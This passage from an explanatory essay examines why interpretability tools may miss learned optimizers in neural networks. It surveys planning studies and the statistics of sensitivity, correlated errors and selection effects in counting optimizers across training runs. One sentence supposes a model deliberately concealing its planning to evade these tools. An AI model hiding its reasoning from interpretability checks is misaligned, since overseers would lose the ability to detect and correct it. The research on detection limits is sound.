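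The rule improves specificity but may lower sensitivity, because the researcher will miss any value that the network stores in a form no linear matching can capture. It is hard to know how often this happens. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly nonlinear way, but reports no known example in a large language model of a nonlinearly stored value that affects the output.

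Another defense is to test the matching on data unlike the data used to build it. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible matching on one set of names and tested it on different ones, its accuracy was low, as one would expect if it worked like a memorized table. Such a test seems a better safeguard than only requiring the matching to be linear, although flexible matchings did generalize to new examples in some of the team's less demanding tests.

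### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Several explanations can pass even under fairly strict rules. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One can compute this as "at least one, and not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network was small enough for them to examine every possible circuit.

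The researchers found 85 circuits that computed the function perfectly on their own. The circuits averaged about 536 readings each. A reading is a way to describe a circuit's neurons as logical steps that is consistent with their activations. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each would pass the replacement test. They found 159 such places, including some for both algorithms. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of readings per network rose from 38 to 910,000.

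Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations but still left more than one. Preferring simple explanations didn't narrow them to one either. It is unclear how much of this applies to large models, although Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 perfect circuits in just the last few layers of a network that recognizes handwritten digits.

Thousands of explanations that all predict the network's behavior correctly would be harmless to someone counting optimizers if they agreed on whether the network searches. But if some described a search and others described a set of heuristics, the verdict would depend on which explanation the researcher happened to find first. Experiments with logic gates can't show how often that would happen.

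### How a real optimizer can escape notice

A researcher may look for something the network does represent but expect it in the wrong form, as probably happened when the first Sokoban study looked for the values of plans. Similarly, a tool that assumes linear storage may miss information the network stores nonlinearly.

A mechanism can also be spread over many parts. Suppose sixteen attention heads each add 0.1 to the log odds of a move. Removing any one would make almost no difference, but removing all sixteen would lower the move's probability from 50% to 17%. This may be why no single look-ahead head stood out in some types of chess puzzle.

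Some mechanisms run only on certain inputs. If a network searches on 5% of inputs, a researcher who examines twenty at random has a 36% chance of seeing no search. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* found this variation when Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, wrote computer programs. One task was to calculate the *n*th tetrahedral number, which is *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6. Just before the model wrote the first bracket of the formula, a feature for the "2" in (*n* + 2) was already active. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model wrote a different calculation that gave wrong answers. In other tasks, and sometimes a few tokens away in the same program, the model improvised, choosing each token only when it reached it.

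Finally, a tool may explain only part of a model. Interpretability methods for large language models often replace some of the computation with a simpler approximation, and the results won't show a plan that the approximation leaves out. A model that deliberately concealed its planning could make any of these misses more likely.

### Planning a rhyme

The best-known study of planning in a language model used a partial method of this kind. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and looked for features that represented possible rhymes. Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The model normally ended that line with "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended it with "a powerful habit".

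This is good evidence of look-ahead, because suppressing a future word changed the words leading up to it. It also goes a little further than most studies of planning in language models, because the model represented two candidates at once. But a search would have to evaluate the candidates and pick one, and the experiment doesn't show how the model chose between them.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* gave the same line to Gemma-2-2B, which replied with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The reply rhymes, but the model's features for "habit" affected the output only at the very end. Other features responded to the sound of the first line and to the idea of compulsion in "had to grab it", and these seem to have combined late to produce the rhyme. The researchers concluded that Gemma improvises the rhyme, whereas Haiku plans it.

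That may be right, since Gemma-2-2B is a small model, but the method could also have missed a plan. To keep the analysis manageable, the researchers looked only at a set of features large enough to recover at least 60% of the model's original prediction, so a plan could have been among the features they left out. Their definition of planning is also strict, because suppressing a planned word must change the next token, change at least one token on the way to the planned word, and remove the planned word itself. A model that had already selected "habit" but would have begun the line with "A" anyway would fail the first condition at that point.

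The researchers allowed a third verdict, "can't say", for cases such as a planned word that already appears in the prompt, and left these cases out of their totals. Anyone estimating sensitivity from such a study would have to decide how to treat them, because counting only the clear cases would make the method look more reliable than it is.

Later work has tried to make the tests easier to run on many models. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) proposes much simpler techniques than the one used on Haiku and applies them to rhymes and to answering questions. The results of simpler tests still depend on which position in the text is tested. *Where's the Plan?* cites a 2026 study in which most open models with up to 30 billion parameters kept the information that guides their rhymes at the last word of the first line. Patching only the line break would have shown no effect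 in those models.

It is debatable whether such a model plans at all. It might have chosen "rabbit" as soon as it read "grab it", and stored the choice there. Or it might look back at "grab it" whenever it needs the target sound, and choose a word only at the end. Changing the activations at "grab it" would change the rhyme in both cases, so the experimenter also has to check whether a particular rhyme word was already affecting the words leading up to it.

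## What missed optimizers do to the evidence from repeated runs

If a tool misses some optimizers, a count of how often training produces them will tend to be too low, and researchers may not know by how much. Nobody appears to have made such a count on a large scale. The closest is work on the original Sokoban network and four others trained with different seeds, but five networks are too few to estimate a rate. Researchers have compared many more runs on simpler problems to see which algorithm each network had learned. The answer depended on the training data, small details of the network's design and when they looked.

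### Memorized tasks or a general method

In the regression experiments of von Oswald and colleagues, every prompt had new coefficients, so a network gained nothing by memorizing them. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues instead trained transformers on a fixed list of tasks. Each task was a set of eight coefficients, and each prompt contained up to 16 slightly noisy examples from one task. The researchers varied the length of the list, up to about a million tasks.

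A network could do well in training by memorizing the list. It would compare the examples in the prompt with what each memorized task predicts, then average the tasks' coefficients, giving more weight to tasks that fit better. At the noise level in these experiments, a task whose squared errors add up to 1 more than another's would get about a seventh of the other's weight. This strategy is optimal on the listed tasks but does badly on new ones. The network could instead use ridge regression, which ignores the list and works for any coefficients.

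With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer performed almost exactly like the memorizing strategy. With longer lists, it moved toward ridge regression. The researchers located the switch by giving the network more training on the same tasks. With a few thousand to 16,384 tasks, more training moved its predictions away from ridge regression. With 32,768 or more, the extra training moved them closer, even though memorizing would have given a lower training error. A smaller transformer switched somewhere between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

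The rate at which training produces the general method therefore depends on the number of training tasks. If someone trained fifty seeds on 1,000 tasks and fifty more on 100,000, the rates would probably be close to 0% and 100%, respectively.

It is also unclear which group would contain the optimizers. Raventós and colleagues compared the networks' predictions and did not examine how the networks computed them. But a network that actually used the memorizing strategy would score a large set of stored options by their squared error and favor the best, which is closer to search in the 2019 sense than computing ridge regression with a formula.

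Below the threshold, the smaller transformer's predictions first approached ridge regression and then turned back toward memorizing. The time of this turn was roughly proportional to the square root of the number of tasks. Someone who examined such a network early in training would have classified it as a general learner.

### An ability that fades

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found a clearer case of an algorithm that appears and then disappears. Each of their training prompts contained eight labeled pictures of handwritten characters and a ninth picture to label. The ninth character always appeared among the first eight, so the network could copy its label from the prompt. But each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could also memorize the labels.

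To find out which the network was doing, the researchers replaced the labels in some test prompts with 0 and 1 at random. A network that relied on memory would do no better than chance on these prompts. Accuracy on them rose early in training and later fell, while the training error kept decreasing. Chan and colleagues had earlier used the same settings but stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. Adding layers did not prevent the decline, but penalizing large weights may.

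They used two seeds, which behaved alike. A hundred runs stopped at 500,000 steps would probably have behaved alike too, and would have shown no sign that the ability was temporary.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much of the same group, looked inside a two-layer version. The network ended up with a hybrid strategy. It matched a character with its label from memory, but it could do this only if the right label was somewhere in the prompt.

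The attention heads in the second layer hardly changed during the switch. They were induction heads, which researchers usually credit with in-context learning, and they kept copying labels from the prompt. The first layer changed more, because it stopped passing along information about which picture came before each label. To check this, the researchers put the second layer from the end of training into copies of the network saved at earlier points. Except in copies from early in training, this barely changed the network's behavior. An observer who treated the second-layer heads as the sign of in-context learning would have kept detecting it after the network had stopped relying on it.

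### Two ways to add on a clock face

Networks can also differ when they solve the same problem perfectly. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. Their clock had 59 hours, but a 12-hour clock is easier to picture. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. One way to calculate this is to add angles. The 10 is at 300° and the 3 is at 90°, which add up to 390°. Subtracting a full turn leaves 30°, the position of the 1. The researchers call this the Clock algorithm.

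The Pizza algorithm finds the point halfway between the 10 and the 3. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1 o'clock lie on the same line through the center, so the network only has to work out which slice of the pizza the midpoint is in. This fails for numbers on opposite sides, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the center itself. Networks get around the problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

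The researchers built two measures to sort networks automatically. The first measures how similarly the two inputs influence the answer, and gave 99% for a typical Pizza network and 33% for a typical Clock network. The second measures whether the network's confidence depends on how far apart the inputs are. By these measures, networks with attention mostly switched off tended to learn Pizza, and those with normal attention tended to learn Clock. In wider networks, the shift from Pizza to Clock came at a higher level of attention.

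Both measures assume that the network arranges the numbers in circles. Only 34% of the one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did so. The rest used lines, more complicated curves or other arrangements that the researchers left for later study. A report that covered only Clock and Pizza would have omitted most of the networks.

Research comparing several seeds of a language model is less advanced. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) followed nine seeds of a 14-million-parameter model through 154 checkpoints each, looking for attention heads that help distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words. *Position* (2026) cites a finding by Rivière and Trott that the most important of these heads are in different layers in different seeds. A tool that looked for a mechanism only where it was in the first seed could therefore miss it in others. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025)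 reports that four seeds had strikingly similar large-scale structure, but it studied only one of them closely. According to *Position*, researchers who find a circuit in one model typically don't know whether it exists in another seed or at an earlier point in training.

### Correcting a count

If researchers knew how often their tool was wrong, they could correct for it. Let π be the share of runs that produce an optimizer, Se the tool's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The chance that a run gives a positive result is

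π·Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)

The first part comes from real optimizers that the tool detects, and the second from false positives. Solving for π gives

π = (share of positives + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978).

All the error rates for networks in the rest of this section are invented for illustration. Suppose 20 of 50 runs produce an optimizer, and a tool has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 90%. On average, it detects 10 of the 20 optimizers and wrongly flags 3 of the other 30 networks, so 13 of the 50 runs, or 26%, test positive. The formula gives (0.26 + 0.9 − 1)/(0.5 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.4, which is the true share of runs that produce an optimizer.

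The correction is very unstable when the tool is weak. One more positive result would raise the estimate by 5 percentage points in this example, but by 20 points if the tool's sensitivity were 20%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about the same instability when one AI model grades another.

Mistakes in the error rates matter just as much. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. An earlier study had found that the test had a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%, and correcting for these rates reduces the estimate to 2.4%. But the specificity came from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected estimate would have been 5.7% if none of them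 had tested positive, and below zero if two had. The estimate was this uncertain even though the researchers had a good laboratory method for establishing who was infected.

### Twenty runs without a detection

Suppose a team trains 20 networks and detects no optimizers. If the tool never gives false positives, the chance of this result is (1 − π·Se)<sup>20</sup>. The 95% upper bound on π is the highest rate at which 20 negatives would happen at least 5% of the time. With a perfect tool, the bound is 14%, so the team could reasonably conclude that optimizers are uncommon. With a less sensitive tool, the bound is higher, so the same result is much weaker evidence for that conclusion.

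| Sensitivity | Upper bound after 20 negatives | Upper bound after 100 negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14% | 3% |
| 90% | 15% | 3% |
| 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 30% | 46% | 10% |
| 10% | None | 30% |

If a tool's sensitivity is below about 14%, twenty negative results set no upper bound on the share of runs that produce an optimizer. For example, even if all twenty runs had produced one, a tool with a sensitivity of 10% would miss every optimizer 12% of the time.

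The Rogan-Gladen formula does not help here. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that caught only about a fifth of the types of fault in other AI systems' conversations. In one case the judge reported no faults, and the paper notes that reweighting cannot recover the true rate when there are no positives to reweight.

According to the table, a team can make up for poor sensitivity with more runs. At a sensitivity of 30%, about 70 negatives give the same bound as 20 from a perfect tool. This holds only if the tool's misses are independent, meaning that missing the optimizer in one run doesn't make the tool more likely to miss it in another.

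### Errors that every run shares

Misses often have a common cause. If networks of a certain design store their plans in a form that a probe can't read, the probe will fail on every seed. A team that examines all its networks too early in training will likewise miss the optimizer in each one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) discusses the same problem in software. A program may pass thousands of tests because it works, because all the tests were easy, or because the procedure that checks the results can't detect a failure. More passes of the same kind don't show which explanation is right.

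Suppose one hypothesis is that 80% of runs produce an optimizer and another is that 10% do, and each run is tested with a tool that has 90% sensitivity and no false positives. A negative result has probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28 under the first hypothesis and 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91 under the second, so it favors the lower rate by 3.25 to 1. If all 20 runs test negative and the misses are independent, the results favor the lower rate by 3.25<sup>20</sup>, or about 17 billion, to 1.

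Now suppose there is an even chance that the tool is blind to every optimizer in this experiment. If it is blind, 20 negatives are certain under both hypotheses. The ratio becomes

(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.91<sup>20</sup>) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.28<sup>20</sup>) ≈ 1.15

The evidence falls from 17 billion to 1 to almost nothing. A much smaller chance of blindness also does a lot of damage.

| Chance that the tool is blind in every run | Odds for the lower rate after 6 negatives | After 20 negatives | After 100 negatives |
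|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 to 1 | 17 billion to 1 | 10<sup>51</sup> to 1 |
| 1% | 55 to 1 | 16 to 1 | 1.01 to 1 |
| 50% | 1.6 to 1 | 1.15 to 1 | 1.0001 to 1 |

In the middle row, the evidence gets weaker as negative results accumulate. Even if only 10% of runs produce an optimizer, the chance that a working tool finds nothing in 100 runs is less than one in 10,000. After that many negatives, the most likely explanation under either hypothesis is that the tool doesn't work. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyzes this effect in archaeology, legal evidence and cryptography, and finds that even a low rate of systemic failure makes high confidence very difficult to reach.

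A single detection can therefore be better evidence that optimizers are rare than no detections. If the tool never gives false positives and finds one optimizer in 20 runs, it can't be blind, and the odds for the lower rate rise from 1.15:1 to about 660 million:1. But if the tool also flags 1% of the networks in which it would otherwise find no optimizer, the one detection might easily be a mistake, and the odds are only about 2.7:1.

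Positive results can share an error too. If a probe finds the coming rhyme because the first line already determines it, the probe will probably succeed in every seed. Fifty such successes would be no better evidence of planning than one.

### No agreed standard to measure against

A tool's error rates also depend on how researchers define an optimizer.

Suppose a tool flags 20 of 50 networks. Under a loose definition, 40 of the 50 are optimizers, including all 20 that the tool flagged, so its sensitivity is 50% and its specificity 100%. Under a strict definition, only 10 are optimizers, and the tool flagged all of them, so its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity 75%. From the same 20 positives, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives a rate of 80% under the loose definition and 20% under the strict one, and each rate is correct for its definition.

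In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that the Clock and Pizza networks use two versions of one more general algorithm. This algorithm sorts the numbers into overlapping groups in several ways and finds the answer that fits every grouping. They compare it with breadth-first search, which is the same algorithm whether a programmer stores the data in a linked list or a queue.

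Later that year, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and argued that the Clock algorithm doesn't occur in practice. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs and downloaded the weights of the original Clock and Pizza networks. The signals reaching a network's first layer of ordinary neurons should form a ring if the network has already added the angles, as Clock does, and fill a disc if it combines the two positions as Pizza does. The signals in both downloaded networks filled a disc.

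The two networks still differ on the 2023 measures, so the disagreement is partly about how large a difference must be to count as a different algorithm. The newer argument relies on a simplified model of how the neurons respond, though experiments support that model fairly well. Either way, someone who counted Clock networks could have reported a large number in 2023 and zero in 2025 for the same set of trained networks. Modular addition is also a much better-defined task than optimization.

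Epidemiologists can estimate a test's error rates even when no perfect test exists. Lewis and Torgerson (2012) explain in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* that one test on one population gives only the share of positives, which is not enough to work out the prevalence and the test's sensitivity and specificity. Three tests on the same population can give eight patterns of positives and negatives. Since the total is fixed, seven of the eight counts are independent, which is enough to estimate the prevalence and the sensitivity and specificity of each test.

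Researchers could try this with a probe, a patching experiment and a test of whether the network benefits from extra time. However, the method requires the tests' errors to be independent, and Lewis and Torgerson warn that they may not be when tests have a similar biological basis. Two tools that both assume linear storage would tend to miss the same networks. The calculation also doesn't show what the three tests are detecting. If all of them respond to readable plans, it will estimate how common readable plans are, whether or not the networks search.

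### Nets that catch only some fish

*The Philosophy of Fish* (The Waiter's Pad, 2020) reproduces part of the astronomer Arthur Eddington's story about a scientist who studies sea life with a net. After examining the catch, the scientist concludes that all sea creatures have gills and that none is less than two inches long. Today in Science History quotes the continuation, in which an onlooker objects that the net can't catch anything smaller. The scientist answers that anything the net can't catch isn't fish and is outside the subject.

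If a fishing net catches only large fish, the catch fits the conclusion that all fish are large, but anyone who measured the holes in the net could have predicted the same catch beforehand. Researchers can likewise check whether a pattern among known learned optimizers could have been predicted from the method used to find them. For example, a simple probe could read the plan in Bush and colleagues' Sokoban network because the network stored it square by square. If other networks spread their plans out in a more complicated way, the same kind of probe would find fewer of them, and the known examples would all look alike.

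Uneven detection also affects the correction for missed optimizers. Suppose 40 of 100 runs produce an optimizer. In 20 of these networks, the mechanism is in one place, and a tool detects it 80% of the time. In the other 20, the mechanism is spread over many parts, and the tool detects it 5% of the time. On average, the tool will find 16 of the compact optimizers and one of the spread-out ones. If the researchers then measure the tool's sensitivity on planted mechanisms that resemble the ones they have found, they will get 80%. Dividing 17% by 0.8 gives a corrected rate of about 21%, roughly half the true rate of 40%.

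*Categorizing Selection Effects* distinguishes selection by an instrument from selection by classification, which happens before anyone collects data. A researcher who defines an optimizer as something that compares complete plans has already excluded the Sokoban network's square-by-square method, and better instruments won't change that.

### Choosing where to fish

Researchers also have good reasons to choose tasks that seem to need planning. Taufeeque and colleagues chose a Sokoban network that other researchers already suspected of planning. Jenner and colleagues kept only the chess puzzles in which look-ahead seemed most likely to matter. These were sensible ways to find out whether look-ahead can exist, but the results are a poor guide to how common it is.

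Suppose 5% of training tasks are puzzles of this kind, and 80% of runs on them produce an optimizer, compared with 2% of runs on other tasks. Across all tasks the rate is 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 2% = 5.9%. Even with a perfect tool and hundreds of seeds, a team that studied only puzzles would report 80%, which is accurate for puzzles but far too high for training in general.

Researchers may also guess wrongly about which tasks produce the algorithm they want. In the 2025 experiments by Singh and colleagues, networks made very slow progress when they could solve the data only by learning from the prompt, which is called in-context learning. They learned to do this much sooner when memory also worked, because the two strategies share some parts. A team that used only tasks that require in-context learning might have concluded that it rarely appears.

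Researchers have less choice with language models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points out that the available models aren't a representative sample of the possible ones, because companies and laboratories train them for their own purposes. Few developers release models trained from several seeds, or saved copies from different stages of training. The Pythia models are an exception, which helps explain why so many of these studies use them.

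### Going back to the weights

Researchers can address most of these problems because they can re-examine a trained network after a study ends. Two years after the original study, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested their account on the same networks that had seemed to contradict it. Taufeeque and colleagues changed their verdict on a Sokoban network after examining it again with different methods. If a new tool detects a kind of optimizer that older tools missed, anyone who has kept the weights can run it on the old networks and correct the count.

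Researchers can also repeat the examination without retraining the network, by training several sparse autoencoders on it with different seeds. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features stay the same when the seed changes. Comparing the autoencoders would show how much of the tool's error is random, though it wouldn't reveal anything they all miss.

Planted mechanisms can help with that. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses Gupta and colleagues' training method to make networks that do the same task by different known programs. If some of the programs searched and others used heuristics, a team could measure its detection method's sensitivity and specificity before examining its own runs. The arithmetic above is least reliable if the method misses every optimizer, and even a few successful detections would make that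 much less likely.

Results from networks trained to imitate a search program might not carry over completely to networks that learned to search by themselves, which may be harder to read. Lewis and Torgerson stress that a test's accuracy depends on the population and can be excellent in the laboratory but poor in the field. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) makes the same point about grading language models, where a correction is useful only if the examples used to measure the errors resemble the ones under study.

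Researchers can also vary the training data to see what the result depends on, as Raventós and colleagues did with the number of tasks. When Singh and colleagues put an exact copy of the ninth picture among the eight in their larger network's prompts, in-context learning showed no sign of fading. Measuring a rate under many conditions is more informative than measuring it across a thousand seeds of a single training setup, because it can show which features of the setup matter.

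We can't do any of this with our own evolutionary past. Fossils don't preserve the connections between neurons, so we can't re-examine an early ancestor's brain with a better instrument. We also can't rerun the last 500 million years with a different climate.
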